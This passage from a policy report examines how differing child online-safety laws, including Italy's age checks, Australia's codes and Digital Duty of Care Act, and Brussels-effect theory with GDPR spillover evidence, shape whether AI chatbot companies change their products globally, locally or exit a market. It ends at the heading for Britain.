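# How differing child online safety laws shape the behaviour of global AI products

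## The products, the laws and the choice companies face

AI chatbots are programs that answer in ordinary language. The biggest, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are roughly the same product across most of the world, but countries and US states have different laws on what a chatbot may say to a child and how a company must find out which users are children. A company with users everywhere therefore has to choose whether to change the product for everyone, change it only where a law applies, or leave the place that passed the law.

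ChatGPT already treats a 15-year-old in Brazil differently from a 15-year-old in Italy. In Brazil, software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if it probably does, switches on extra protections, according to OpenAI's *The Brazilian Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users who are content to keep the teen protections don't need to verify their age. In Italy, users must verify their age by a deadline. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that an outside company, Persona, carries out the check using a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI deactivates the accounts of users who miss the deadline, and users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to complete the check before they can get their accounts back, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated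 because I didn't verify my age in time*.

Italy has been a special case since 2023, when its data protection agency, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT, partly because the service had no age check for minors. OpenAI got the block lifted that April. The Next Web (2023) reported that visitors from Italian internet addresses then had to enter their birth date and confirm in a pop-up that they were over 18, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. This was the first difference in the Italian version, and any child could get past it by answering falsely. The Italian age check now involves faces and identity cards.

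### How many children use chatbots

Two regulators ran large surveys in 2026. One was eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which questioned a demographically representative sample of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that 79% had ever used an AI assistant or an AI companion, and 8% had used a companion, meaning an app marketed by its maker as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance. Among the 2.5 million Australians of that age, that would be about 2 million users of either kind of chatbot and 200,000 users of companions. The most popular companion app, Character.AI, had been used by 5% of the children. In the previous four weeks, 66% had used an assistant or a companion, and 4% had used a companion.

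Emotional use of chatbots extends well beyond the 8% of children who had ever opened a companion app. Of the children who had used any chatbot, 54% had used it for what eSafety classes as companion-type purposes, or about 43% of the whole sample. That category is broad enough to include a question about physical health. On a narrower measure, 22% of users had chatted about their feelings or about challenges in their lives. That is about 17% of all the children, twice that 8%, so most of this activity must be happening in general assistants. For legal purposes, a *companion chatbot* is one that can sustain a friendly, emotional or romantic relationship with a user, and some laws define the term broadly enough to cover ChatGPT and its rivals.

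Ofcom, the British communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, and announced the results on 24 November in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age. (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same 81% for ages 11 to 17, which looks like a mistake.) Of the users, 53% mentioned schoolwork and 9% mentioned company or someone to talk to. A Bengali-language article on the survey by the news service bdnews24.com (2026) adds that 35% of the child users open a chatbot daily, and that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had roleplayed with one.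 Among 2,081 adults, 64% had recently used a chatbot.

The 9% may be an underestimate, because parents took part in the same survey and a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of that as company. An earlier British survey of 1,000 children, in Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots*, found that 64% used chatbots and 35% of those users said it was like talking to a friend. The surveys' wording and samples differ too much to infer a trend from 64% to 81% or to rank Britain against Australia.

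Lawmakers began to act in 2025 after a run of alarming cases. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) recounts how Reuters found that Meta's internal policies let its chatbot hold "sensual" conversations with minors. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI (Saha, Yu and Wang, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, 2026). Existing laws also fitted chatbots badly, because they were written for websites with a stock of material to classify. Most of the US state laws on pornography, for example, apply once about a third of a site is pornographic. A chatbot has no such stock because it composes each reply on the spot.

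### Where a company can change a chatbot

What a child sees on the screen comes out of several layers of software, and a company can intervene at any of them.

The deepest layer is the trained model, the network that produces the text. Training is expensive, and a second model for children would need its own testing and upkeep, so companies have a strong reason to serve one model to everybody. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a help page about the version for under-18s, describes that version as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and settings. Some companies, however, switch models mid-conversation. Chai, a companion app, told eSafety that when it flags a user's message as inappropriate, it switches to a model it has trained to tell the user so.

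The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model about its role, tone and limits. Adding a line for some accounts to say that the user may be a minor takes almost no work. How well the line works depends on how well the model has been trained to behave differently with minors. A company can train the model once and then use the prompt to set its behaviour for each account.

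Companies also use filters, separate programs that check what the user types and what the model produces. In its document for Brazil, OpenAI lists several: classifiers, which sort text or images into permitted and forbidden kinds; hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images; and blocklists. A company can set a filter more strictly for one age group or country with little effort. But Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test on conversations between young people and generative AI in which even the best moderation system missed roughly one risky exchange in three. Small companies may barely use filters. eSafety found that in the third quarter of 2025 two companion apps, Chub AI and Nomi, were not checking inputs and outputs across all the models they ran.

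Account settings and features are the most visible layer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a product in which parents can link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive a notification in some high-risk situations. The teenager also gets reminders to take a break. A company can also withhold a feature altogether. The changes Character.AI reported to eSafety included limits on open-ended chat with its companions.

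The last tool is to restrict where the product is available. A company that *geo-blocks* a country refuses every user whose internet address appears to be there. This is the bluntest of the tools because it shuts out adults as well as children.

So a company can easily vary every layer except the trained model from one user to the next, provided it knows each user's location and age. An internet address gives a usable guess at location without asking the user, but age is much harder to determine.

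### Finding out who is a child

*Age assurance* covers any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The weakest is *self-declaration*, in which the user states an age or a birth date and nobody checks it. Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi all relied on self-declaration, on app store ratings or on both when eSafety examined them, and the regulator judged that none had robust age assurance. (An app store rating is only a label on the app. A newer method has the phone or the store pass on the age range of the person holding the phone.)

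A company can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* and its help page on the subject explain that ChatGPT's system uses the general topics a person raises, the times of day when the account is active, how long the account has existed and the age the user has stated. The system can overrule a birth date given at sign-up. Other methods require more from the user. Software can estimate age from a selfie, or a checking company can read the birth date on an identity document and compare the document's photograph with a selfie. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports Ofcom research which found that 51% of children aged 8 to 17 in Britain who used popular online services of all kinds had been asked to prove their age, up from 41% before new child-safety duties took effect. The research also found that face estimation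 was now the most common method.

These methods put the burden on different people. When a system predicts age, an adult it wrongly takes for a teenager can correct the mistake with a selfie or an identity document, while a child it takes for an adult has no reason to complain and probably won't. The Italian arrangement requires everyone to go through the check. In principle this catches more children, though that depends on how accurate the checks are in practice. But it also means that millions of adults must show their face or an identity document to a third party. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age estimate. Even so, companies have an obvious reason not to require the check in countries where the law doesn't.

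### What the laws ask for

The duties in these laws fall into three kinds, and they bear on different layers of the product.

A *content rule* requires a company to keep certain material from children. Under Australia's Online Safety Codes and Standards, for example, users younger than 18 should not be able to reach sexually explicit chats or self-harm material, even where adults may lawfully do so. Filters suit this kind of rule, and a company can tighten them only for young users' accounts.

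A *relationship rule* concerns how the chatbot behaves towards the child. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that, with users under 18, ChatGPT should stay away from romantic talk, avoid making a teenager emotionally reliant on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. These rules are company policy, but a legislature could enact the same wording. Filters are much less useful for enforcing rules of this kind. *Children of the Digital Age* gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Each reply may be unobjectionable, and any harm would come from the habit. To comply, a company would have to change how the model talks, through training or the system prompt.

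An *accountability rule* makes a company assess its risks, publish policies, submit to audits or report to a regulator. On 16 October 2025 eSafety used a power of this kind when it sent notices requiring the four companion apps to describe their age checks, filters, testing and staffing over the previous quarter. Such notices do not directly change what a chatbot says, but eSafety records that Chub AI withdrew from Australia during the process and that the other three companies reported improvements they had made or intended to make. The notices were not the only pressure on the companies. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several American families had sued Character.AI over teenagers' deaths and self-harm.

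Any of these kinds of law can fail to protect the children it is meant for. Tech Policy Press warned in 2025 that teenagers who find a restricted version inferior may move to offshore services, or to open models run on their own computers. There is also little evidence yet that the safeguards work for children who stay. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that for most of the risks, researchers had only proposed a remedy. Few of the remedies existed as working tools, and researchers had tested even fewer.

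### Uniform, local, exit

A company facing one of these laws can make a *uniform response*, applying the same changed behaviour in every country. ChatGPT for Teens is close to a pure case. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, reported a global release from 18 August. Some places had to wait a few weeks longer for OpenAI's changes, but that hardly makes the response less uniform. Australia was due to get full access to ChatGPT for Teens only on 8 September, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with Study Hours*. When OpenAI released age prediction in January, the European Union had to wait some weeks longer "to account for regional requirements", as Panzer (2026) put it in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*.

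In a *local response*, the company changes its behaviour only where a law demands it, as OpenAI does with its compulsory check in Italy. In an *exit*, the company withdraws the product from the place that made the rule, as Chub AI did in Australia. Exit is different from closing down everywhere, which Character.AI may do. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says that the service will keep running for now but will shut if no suitable buyer appears.

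OpenAI appears under two headings above, which is probably normal for a large company. A teenager in Milan gets both the worldwide teen version and the Italian identity check. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of a product follow the strictest law than to sort whole companies into groups.

A worldwide change is also weak evidence that any particular law caused it. OpenAI describes age prediction in ChatGPT as part of how it protects minors under Brazil's statute, so the feature could be seen as an example of what scholars call the Brussels effect, the spread of one large market's rules to other places. But the same system runs in countries with no such statute, and OpenAI introduced it after American parents had sued the company.

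## When one country's rule changes a product everywhere, in theory and in earlier cases

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name. She wanted to explain why companies often follow European Union rules even when they sell outside the EU. Her explanation is mainly commercial. A company must obey European rules when it serves European customers. If a second, laxer version of its product for everyone else would cost more than it brings in, the company sells everyone the European version.

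The California effect is a similar, older idea from the United States. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, also law professors, wrote that General Motors builds all its US cars to California's emission standards because that is cheaper than making special cars for California. But the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that David Vogel, who usually gets the credit for the term, meant something different. Vogel described how companies that had to meet a strict standard in one place had a reason to lobby for the same standard in others.

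The Brussels effect can be *de facto*, when companies apply the strict rule in places where no law makes them, or *de jure*, when lawmakers in those places copy the rule. A de facto effect can turn into a de jure one through lobbying, because a company that already follows the rule everywhere loses little if another country adopts it, while its purely local rivals lose more. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, looked for examples of this and found only one EU regulation, an environmental auditing scheme, where anyone had demonstrated it. They thought it was more common for lawmakers to copy a rule because they think the European text is good, or because the EU pushes it in international bodies or makes trade depend on it. A copied law can also achieve very little. More than a dozen countries imitated the EU's 1985 directive on liability for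 defective products, which had not led to much litigation in the EU itself.

### The five conditions, applied to a chatbot for children

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: the market is large, its regulators are capable, their rules are strict, the target of the rules can't move away, and companies can't cheaply make separate versions of the product for different markets. Scholars have applied her theory to food, chemicals and software. A chatbot safeguard for children meets some of these conditions better than others.

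Market size matters in two ways, which Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish. The bigger a market is in absolute terms, the less likely companies are to abandon it. The bigger it is relative to the rest of the world, the more sense it makes to sell the version made for it everywhere. The EU, with about 450 million people, is strong on both counts, and Australia is weak on both. A company that geo-blocks a country loses the adults there too, so a legislature trying to protect children has leverage from the whole market, not just from the number of children. That leverage is probably enough to keep a company like OpenAI in Australia, although it did not keep Chub AI there.

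Regulatory capacity means both the skill to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them. Skill matters because a well-drafted rule is cheaper to follow. Chatbots are hard to regulate because the same message can produce a harmless reply one day and a harmful one the next, so an inspector who tries a few conversations may learn very little. A regulator needs either the staff to test on a large scale or the power to demand a company's records. Australia's eSafety has that power and has used it. Italy's Garante showed in 2023 that it could get ChatGPT blocked throughout Italy.

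Laws can be strict about different things. Frankenreiter calls two laws "nested" if obeying one means obeying the other. Rules on explicit content are often nearly nested, since a chatbot that refuses sexual chat with anyone under 18 would also satisfy a country that drew the line at 16. Rules on age checks can conflict. If one country required companies to inspect identity documents and another forbade them to collect such documents from minors, no single sign-up process could satisfy both. Other laws differ without conflicting, and a company that wants one product for all of them has to meet every requirement at once, so the "strictest standard" it follows is a combination that no legislature wrote.

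Scholars differ on the meaning of the fourth condition, a target that can't move away. Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025) takes it to mean that regulation barely alters demand for the product. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) takes it to mean that producers can't easily move their business out of the regulated market. Siegmann and Anderljung include both supply and demand, inside and outside the EU. Under each reading, it is doubtful that chatbots meet the condition. Companies can leave, as Chub AI did. Children can't leave the country, but they can switch to an offshore service or an open model. If teenagers elsewhere would also drop a chatbot that became more restrictive, the company has a reason not to extend the restrictions to them.

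The last factor is the cost of splitting the product. Siegmann and Anderljung use "early forking" to mean changing something fundamental early in development, after which the company may have to maintain two separate systems. Filters, system prompts and account settings all come late in development, so a content rule that needs only a stricter filter is easy to confine to one place. A relationship rule is harder to confine if the company has to retrain the model to meet it. Serving the retrained model to everyone may then be cheaper than maintaining two models, unless the system prompt can switch the new behaviour on and off. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that accountability rules on risk management and record-keeping were among the most likely to spread. That seems right for the internal work, since a company with one model needs only one risk process, but it need only send its report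 to the regulator that asked for it.

Safeguards for children also differ from car exhausts in that companies can vary them by users' age as well as by place. With a worldwide teen mode, a company can lose revenue or goodwill only among teenagers, whereas an identity check for all users also annoys adults. One would therefore expect companies to spread teen modes widely and keep compulsory checks local. OpenAI has done roughly that with its worldwide teen version and its identity check in Italy.

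### A worked comparison of costs

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Let R be a company's yearly revenue and s the share of it that comes from the place with the new rule. Let c be the fraction of revenue that the company loses among the users to whom it applies the rule, and D the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for one place. Then:

- a uniform response costs c × R
- a local response costs c × s × R + D
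- exit costs s × R

The figures below are invented and can be read as millions of dollars. In every case, the place supplies 3% of the company's revenue.

| Invented case | Uniform | Local | Exit | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, costly rule (R = 1,000, c = 4%, D = 5) | 40 | 6.2 | 30 | Local |
| Large company, cheap rule (R = 1,000, c = 0.3%, D = 5) | 3 | 5.09 | 30 | Uniform |
| Small company, costly rule (R = 2, c = 4%, D = 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.06 | Exit |

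The large company chooses between one uniform product and a separate local version by comparing D with c × (1 − s) × R, the revenue it would lose by applying the rule where no law requires it. With these numbers, the two are equal when c is about 0.52%. Below that, a separate version costs more than it saves. The small company can't afford a separate version, so it compares c with s. Applying the rule everywhere would cost it 4% of its revenue, but the place with the rule brings in only 3%, so the company leaves that place.

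Market size matters less than the theory's reputation suggests. Suppose the place with the costly rule supplies 25% of the large company's revenue instead of 3%. Leaving would now cost 250, but applying the rule everywhere would still cost 40 and applying it only locally 15, so the company stays and offers a separate version there. In this arithmetic, a larger market mostly keeps companies from leaving, and whether they apply the rule elsewhere depends much more on c and D.

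The number of different laws matters too. Suppose several places, each with 3% of the large company's revenue, pass different costly rules, each needing its own version of the product. Six local versions cost 37.2 and seven cost 43.4, while one product strict enough for all of them costs 40, assuming that combining the rules doesn't raise c. So the company switches to one worldwide product when the seventh law passes. If all seven places had passed the same law, one separate version would have served them for 13.4, and the company would not have switched. Different laws may therefore do more than identical ones to produce a single worldwide product, as long as one product can satisfy them all.

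These formulas leave out several factors, some of them large, and the most obvious is lawsuits. A company that gives Australian teenagers a safeguard but withholds it from American ones may struggle to explain this to an American jury. In the first case above, the uniform response would have to save the company more than 33.8 in legal costs or lost reputation to become the cheapest choice, which is a lot for a company with revenue of 1,000 but conceivable after a death. Parents may also like the safeguard, in which case c could be close to zero or even negative. Building the safeguard costs money before anyone uses it, and only companies that stay bear that cost, which makes exit more attractive to small companies. Finally, a company can stay and ignore the law, at a cost that depends on the size of the fine and the chance that anyone imposes it.

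### Forecasts about the EU's AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft and ChatGPT had not been released. The draft banned a few uses of AI, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems (an estimated 5–15% of the EU market) and required some other systems, including chatbots, to disclose that they were AI. The European Commission estimated that the high-risk duties would cost at most 6–10% of the investment in developing a system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%.

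Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the Act. They expected companies to apply the high-risk rules abroad to medical devices, some worker-management systems and some legal software. They expected less of this for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional, and little for the bans. They thought big American technology companies were the most likely to apply the rules abroad.

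Siegmann and Anderljung's view of the disclosure duty is more useful for chatbots. They gave the duty a modest chance of spreading, because removing the label outside Europe might come to look dishonest. Telling people everywhere that they are talking to an AI costs little, but so does telling only Europeans. In the terms used above, c and D are both tiny, so cost hardly favours either response and other motives decide. The same is probably true of many safeguards for children, such as a reminder to take a break, which costs next to nothing to add or to withhold but looks bad to withhold.

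One of their assumptions has held up poorly for children's chatbots. They thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not regulate more strictly than the EU. They were considering federal regulation of AI in general, though they allowed that Californian rules might influence it. American states have since passed their own rules on chatbots and children.

Alex Engler had already raised the main objection in a June 2022 Brookings essay, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He argued that the Brussels effect works best for manufactured goods, because each variation requires another production line and another round of tests. He called code "far more flexible". Engler expected a strong effect on connected platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users and are difficult to separate by country. He expected a weak effect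 on software that a developer builds separately for each client from local data, such as a tool for sorting job applications.

A general chatbot falls between these examples. All its users share one trained model, which makes it resemble LinkedIn. But each conversation is separate, so a company can give a teenager in Sydney a stricter filter than a teenager in Dallas without disrupting the service. Engler discussed chatbots only in connection with disclosure. He expected websites to show the notice worldwide, because adding a line of text is easier than running a second chatbot for Europeans. He thought phone apps might show it only in Europe, since companies often adapt apps to each country anyway.

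Siegmann and Anderljung claim only that some AI products are expensive to split, so they disagree with Engler more about how many than about the principle. Flexible code also doesn't make a separate version free. Companies change their models often, and someone has to retest the separate version each time, so D is a recurring cost. Still, avoiding the expense of a second factory is a weaker argument for selling a single version of software than of a car, and Engler seems to have the stronger case on this point.

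In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) checked the AI Act against Bradford's conditions and found strictness the most doubtful. For most AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk, the Act requires little beyond disclosure. Other countries had proposed or adopted tougher rules for some of these systems, including Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and a Brazilian bill that would give individuals new rights, so a company could obey the Act and still break the law elsewhere.

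Almada and Radu nevertheless thought a Brussels effect likely, and they worried that countries copying the Act would also copy a weakness in its method. The Act borrows that method from product safety law, which treats a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. They argue that this works badly for harms to fundamental rights, especially those that build up from many acts that are each nearly harmless. The same difficulty arises when a child comes to depend on a chatbot through hundreds of unobjectionable replies.

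Almada and Radu acknowledge that the borrowed method has advantages. European regulators have decades of experience with product safety, companies know what to expect from it, and it may avoid some of the enforcement problems of European data protection. A legislature can also add a relationship rule of its own. But their argument applies to any rule that spreads. The version that spreads most easily may be the one that is easiest to write down and check, which for children's chatbots would favour content filters over rules about dependence.

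Crum doubts that the EU will set the standard. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which independent governments face a problem that none of them knows how to solve, watch one another's attempts and copy whatever seems to work. Influence runs in several directions, and laws may or may not converge. The theory suits children's chatbots fairly well, because nobody yet has much evidence about which safeguards work. One way to test the two theories is to trace where similar laws came from, which should be one large market if Bradford is right and several sources if Crum is right. By March 2025, according to Almada, lawmakers in Colorado and Brazil had drawn on the AI Act, while others in South Korea and Japan had avoided its stricter parts. Almada also expected some companies to fight European rules instead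 of spreading them, particularly where they could confine the rules to Europe by offering a separate version of the product there.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

Much of the confidence in the Brussels effect for digital products comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have it erased, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere that spring, and many commentators took this as proof of the effect. Three groups of researchers have since studied larger numbers of companies.

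*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) studied what websites did rather than what they promised. A typical web page contacts other companies' servers as it loads, for instance to fetch advertisements or count visitors, and these companies can collect data about the visitor. The researchers followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted how many outside domains each site contacted and how many of those replied with a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later. They sorted the sites by where their owners and audiences were, because the GDPR does not apply when both are outside the EU. The table gives the estimated change immediately after the law took effect.

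| Owner of site | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In EU | In EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In EU | Outside EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside EU | In EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside EU | Outside EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The law therefore had a small, temporary spillover on sites beyond its reach. These sites had contacted about 15 outside domains each, so a fall of 2.2% is roughly one domain fewer for every three sites. By November 2018 they were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies had also returned to its old level by October, then fell again for all four groups, possibly because Apple and Firefox had begun to block tracking cookies in their browsers.

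Peukert and colleagues make no strong causal claim, though they think their short-run estimates are probably close to the true effect. The GDPR could have influenced any website in the world, so they had no unaffected group for comparison and relied on the fact that the drop came just when the law took effect. They also checked that Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had broken two months earlier, did not explain the drop. Even if the law did cause it, Bradford's mechanism may not be the reason. Many companies outside the EU were unsure in 2018 whether the GDPR covered them, and some of the sites may have acted out of caution.

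Frankenreiter studied the promises websites make in their privacy policies. He collected the policies of 693 sites roughly once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. For 150 American sites, he used versions from April and October 2018 that were hand-coded on nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data erased. By October, 52 of the 150 sites met most of these requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. In all, 58 sites treated Europeans better in their policies. Amazon rewrote its European policies but not its American one, and Facebook's WhatsApp did much the same in Germany.

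Frankenreiter also tested whether cost explained which companies adopted a uniform policy. If a separate version has a fixed cost, big companies can bear it more easily, so they should split their products more often. (The formulas above give the same result: as R grows, a company loses more by applying the rule where nobody requires it.) But among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, he found that bigger sites were more likely to have a uniform one. His model put the chance at about 24% for a site with 22 million monthly visits and about 40% for an otherwise similar site with 113 million. The share of visitors from the EU should also matter if cost drives the choice, but it made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to have a uniform policy, perhaps because their customers care a great deal about privacy. He suspects that customer demand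 and a wish to avoid intervention by American regulators explain more than the cost of splitting does. Seventy sites is a small sample for such an analysis, and it too had no comparison group outside the GDPR's influence.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem at first to contradict him. According to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two, 75% of the 177 firms they studied used the same privacy policy for Americans and Europeans. They consider their results consistent with the view that the spillover happens because of the cost of following different standards within one firm. The strongest predictor, however, was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that lawyers in the European office may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously, an influence that is hard to include in a calculation of costs.

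The two results differ partly because of what the researchers counted. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but the policy reserved certain rights for Europeans, so it would count as uniform by wording and local by substance. The samples also differ, since Frankenreiter drew on the most visited sites in the United States. The two accounts of cost conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different costs. Marotta-Wurgler says in the interview that firms were more likely to extend the protections that were cheap to provide. That concerns c, the cost of obeying the rule, whereas Frankenreiter's doubts are about D, the cost of splitting the product. Even if splitting cost them almost nothing, companies could extend cheap protections everywhere and confine expensive ones to places that require them.

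Whether a rule changes a product abroad also depends on the kind of change it requires. A website can easily limit a right to erasure to Europeans with a sentence in its policy. Limiting a change to the outside services it contacts takes more work, because those services are built into the site. Frankenreiter notes that his method would miss spillovers in how sites are built. The extra work may also explain why Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites accounted for most of the drop, since their owners had less reason to maintain two designs. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's account settings would be easier to vary by country than its trained model.

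In Frankenreiter's study, four of the five biggest online services made the same changes for all users, although most sites did not. The share of companies that make the same changes for everyone can therefore differ greatly from the share of users, including children, who get them. The study also shows that a uniform response can be temporary. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could have their personal information erased, but in January 2019 it changed the wording so that full deletion was available only "in certain jurisdictions".

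### Britain's Children's Code

Britain's Children's Code, officially the Age Appropriate Design Code, is a precedent closer to this report's subject. Britain's data protection regulator began to enforce it in September 2021. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use should set privacy high by default and avoid nudging children into giving up more data. In the two months before enforcement began, Instagram started making new accounts private by default for users under 16, YouTube did the same for videos uploaded by 13- to 17-year-olds, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The companies also made these changes outside Britain, although Britain is a far smaller market than the EU.

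The timing fits a spillover from the Code, but also other explanations. American politicians were pressing the same companies about children that year, and in May 2021 a large group of state attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Counting the changes that companies announced before and after the Code would be a limited measure of its reach, because the count would treat a new default and a redesigned product as equal and would depend on what companies chose to publicise. It would also lack a comparison group, as the GDPR studies did, because no group of large platforms was free of the Code's influence. Better evidence would come from changes that a company made only in Britain, or from differences between companies that served British children and similar companies that did not.

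## What Australian, British and American law requires of a chatbot used by a child

Judging whether a company changed a chatbot because of a law requires knowing what the law demanded and when it took effect. Legislators passed many of the strictest rules in 2026, but most of them take effect in 2027 or later. A company that tightened restrictions on its chatbot this autumn may have been preparing for the new laws in California and New York, which were not yet in force.

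### Australia

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes have applied to chatbots since 9 March 2026. The technology industry drafted them and eSafety registered them, which made them enforceable. According to eSafety's factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, they cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material that teaches disordered eating or self-harm, including suicide. Adults can still access all of it. A chatbot provider must check users' ages if its product can generate such material "without appropriate safeguards", whether or not it markets the product as a companion. On this wording, a provider does not need to check ages if its chatbot reliably refuses such material to everyone.

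Providers choose how to check age, and the codes don't require government identity documents. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety looks for systemic failures rather than individual children who got past the checks, and it made chatbots one of its first priorities for 2026.

These rules restrict content, not simulated friendship. A companion app can tell a 15-year-old every evening that it missed her without breaking any of the codes, as long as it avoids sex, violence and self-harm.

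The Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November, is broader. Online services must take "appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported, and must assess their risks every year. Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026) cites a section of the bill that covers services using an internet connection to generate material with AI. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law exempts low-risk small businesses. The duty starts 12 months after Royal Assent, so not before late November 2027. It then replaces the industry codes, as Information Age confirms. The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, scheduled the codes' repeal for the day the duty begins.

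The duty concerns how a service works as a whole. *Digital duty of care for Australia*, an issues paper published by the Department of Infrastructure in May 2026, explained that a provider would not be liable for individual pieces of harmful content, though frequent instances could count as evidence of a breach. This suits a gradual harm such as dependence on a chatbot rather well. But the design features that the draft singled out as harmful came from social media. The law firm Lander & Rogers lists recommender systems, infinite scrolling, counts of likes and views, and disappearing content, and a one-to-one companion chatbot may have none of these.

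Australia's House of Representatives dealt with part of this problem on 28 October, when it accepted an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the amendment targets chatbot material or conduct that both imitates emotional closeness and leads a child to depend on the chatbot instead of on other people. A homework tutor that a child relies on for every essay simulates no intimacy, and a flirtatious character that a child tries only once has probably created no dependence. eSafety might also have to show that the chatbot was drawing the child away from other people, which would be hard to establish from chat logs alone. The amendment widens the bill's definition of harm but doesn't stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot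 restrictions* notes.

The government changed the bill again in November to win the Greens' votes in the Senate. Reports of the final bill describe higher penalties, a right to sue and new wording about hostility to women. They don't mention any change to the chatbot clause, so it probably became law as the House had worded it.

The maximum penalty under the Act is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The percentage applies to companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. For smaller companies the maximum is the flat sum, which could be many times the annual revenue of a small companion app and gives such an app another reason to leave Australia.

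From late 2027, Australian users will also be able to sue. According to Called It, claimants will have to prove that the provider failed in its duty and that the failure contributed substantially to their harm, and a single harmful conversation does not in itself prove a breach. Courts will be able to award damages for emotional distress, among other things. A claimant will have until their 21st birthday or six years after the harm, whichever is later, so a child harmed at ten would have about eleven years to sue. Lawsuits, the largest item missing from the cost formulas in the previous section, will therefore be a risk in Australia as well as America.

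The Act also gives eSafety powers over "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. In the September draft, these powers start the day after Royal Assent. If eSafety has reasonable grounds to believe that an app was predominantly designed or is predominantly used for this purpose, it can order an app store or search engine to remove the app or links to it within 24 hours. Because the order goes to the store or search engine, it can work even when the developer is anonymous or abroad. The word "predominantly" excludes a general assistant that a few users have tricked into making such a picture, although the wider duty of care could still apply.

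Companies may hesitate to build much for a duty that could be short-lived. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 elections, which might come only months after the duty starts. The US ambassador objected that the Act would burden American companies more than their competitors. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, however, reports that an earlier review recommended a duty of care partly because it would bring Australia closer to the main overseas regimes and so make compliance cheaper for companies that work across borders.

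### Britain

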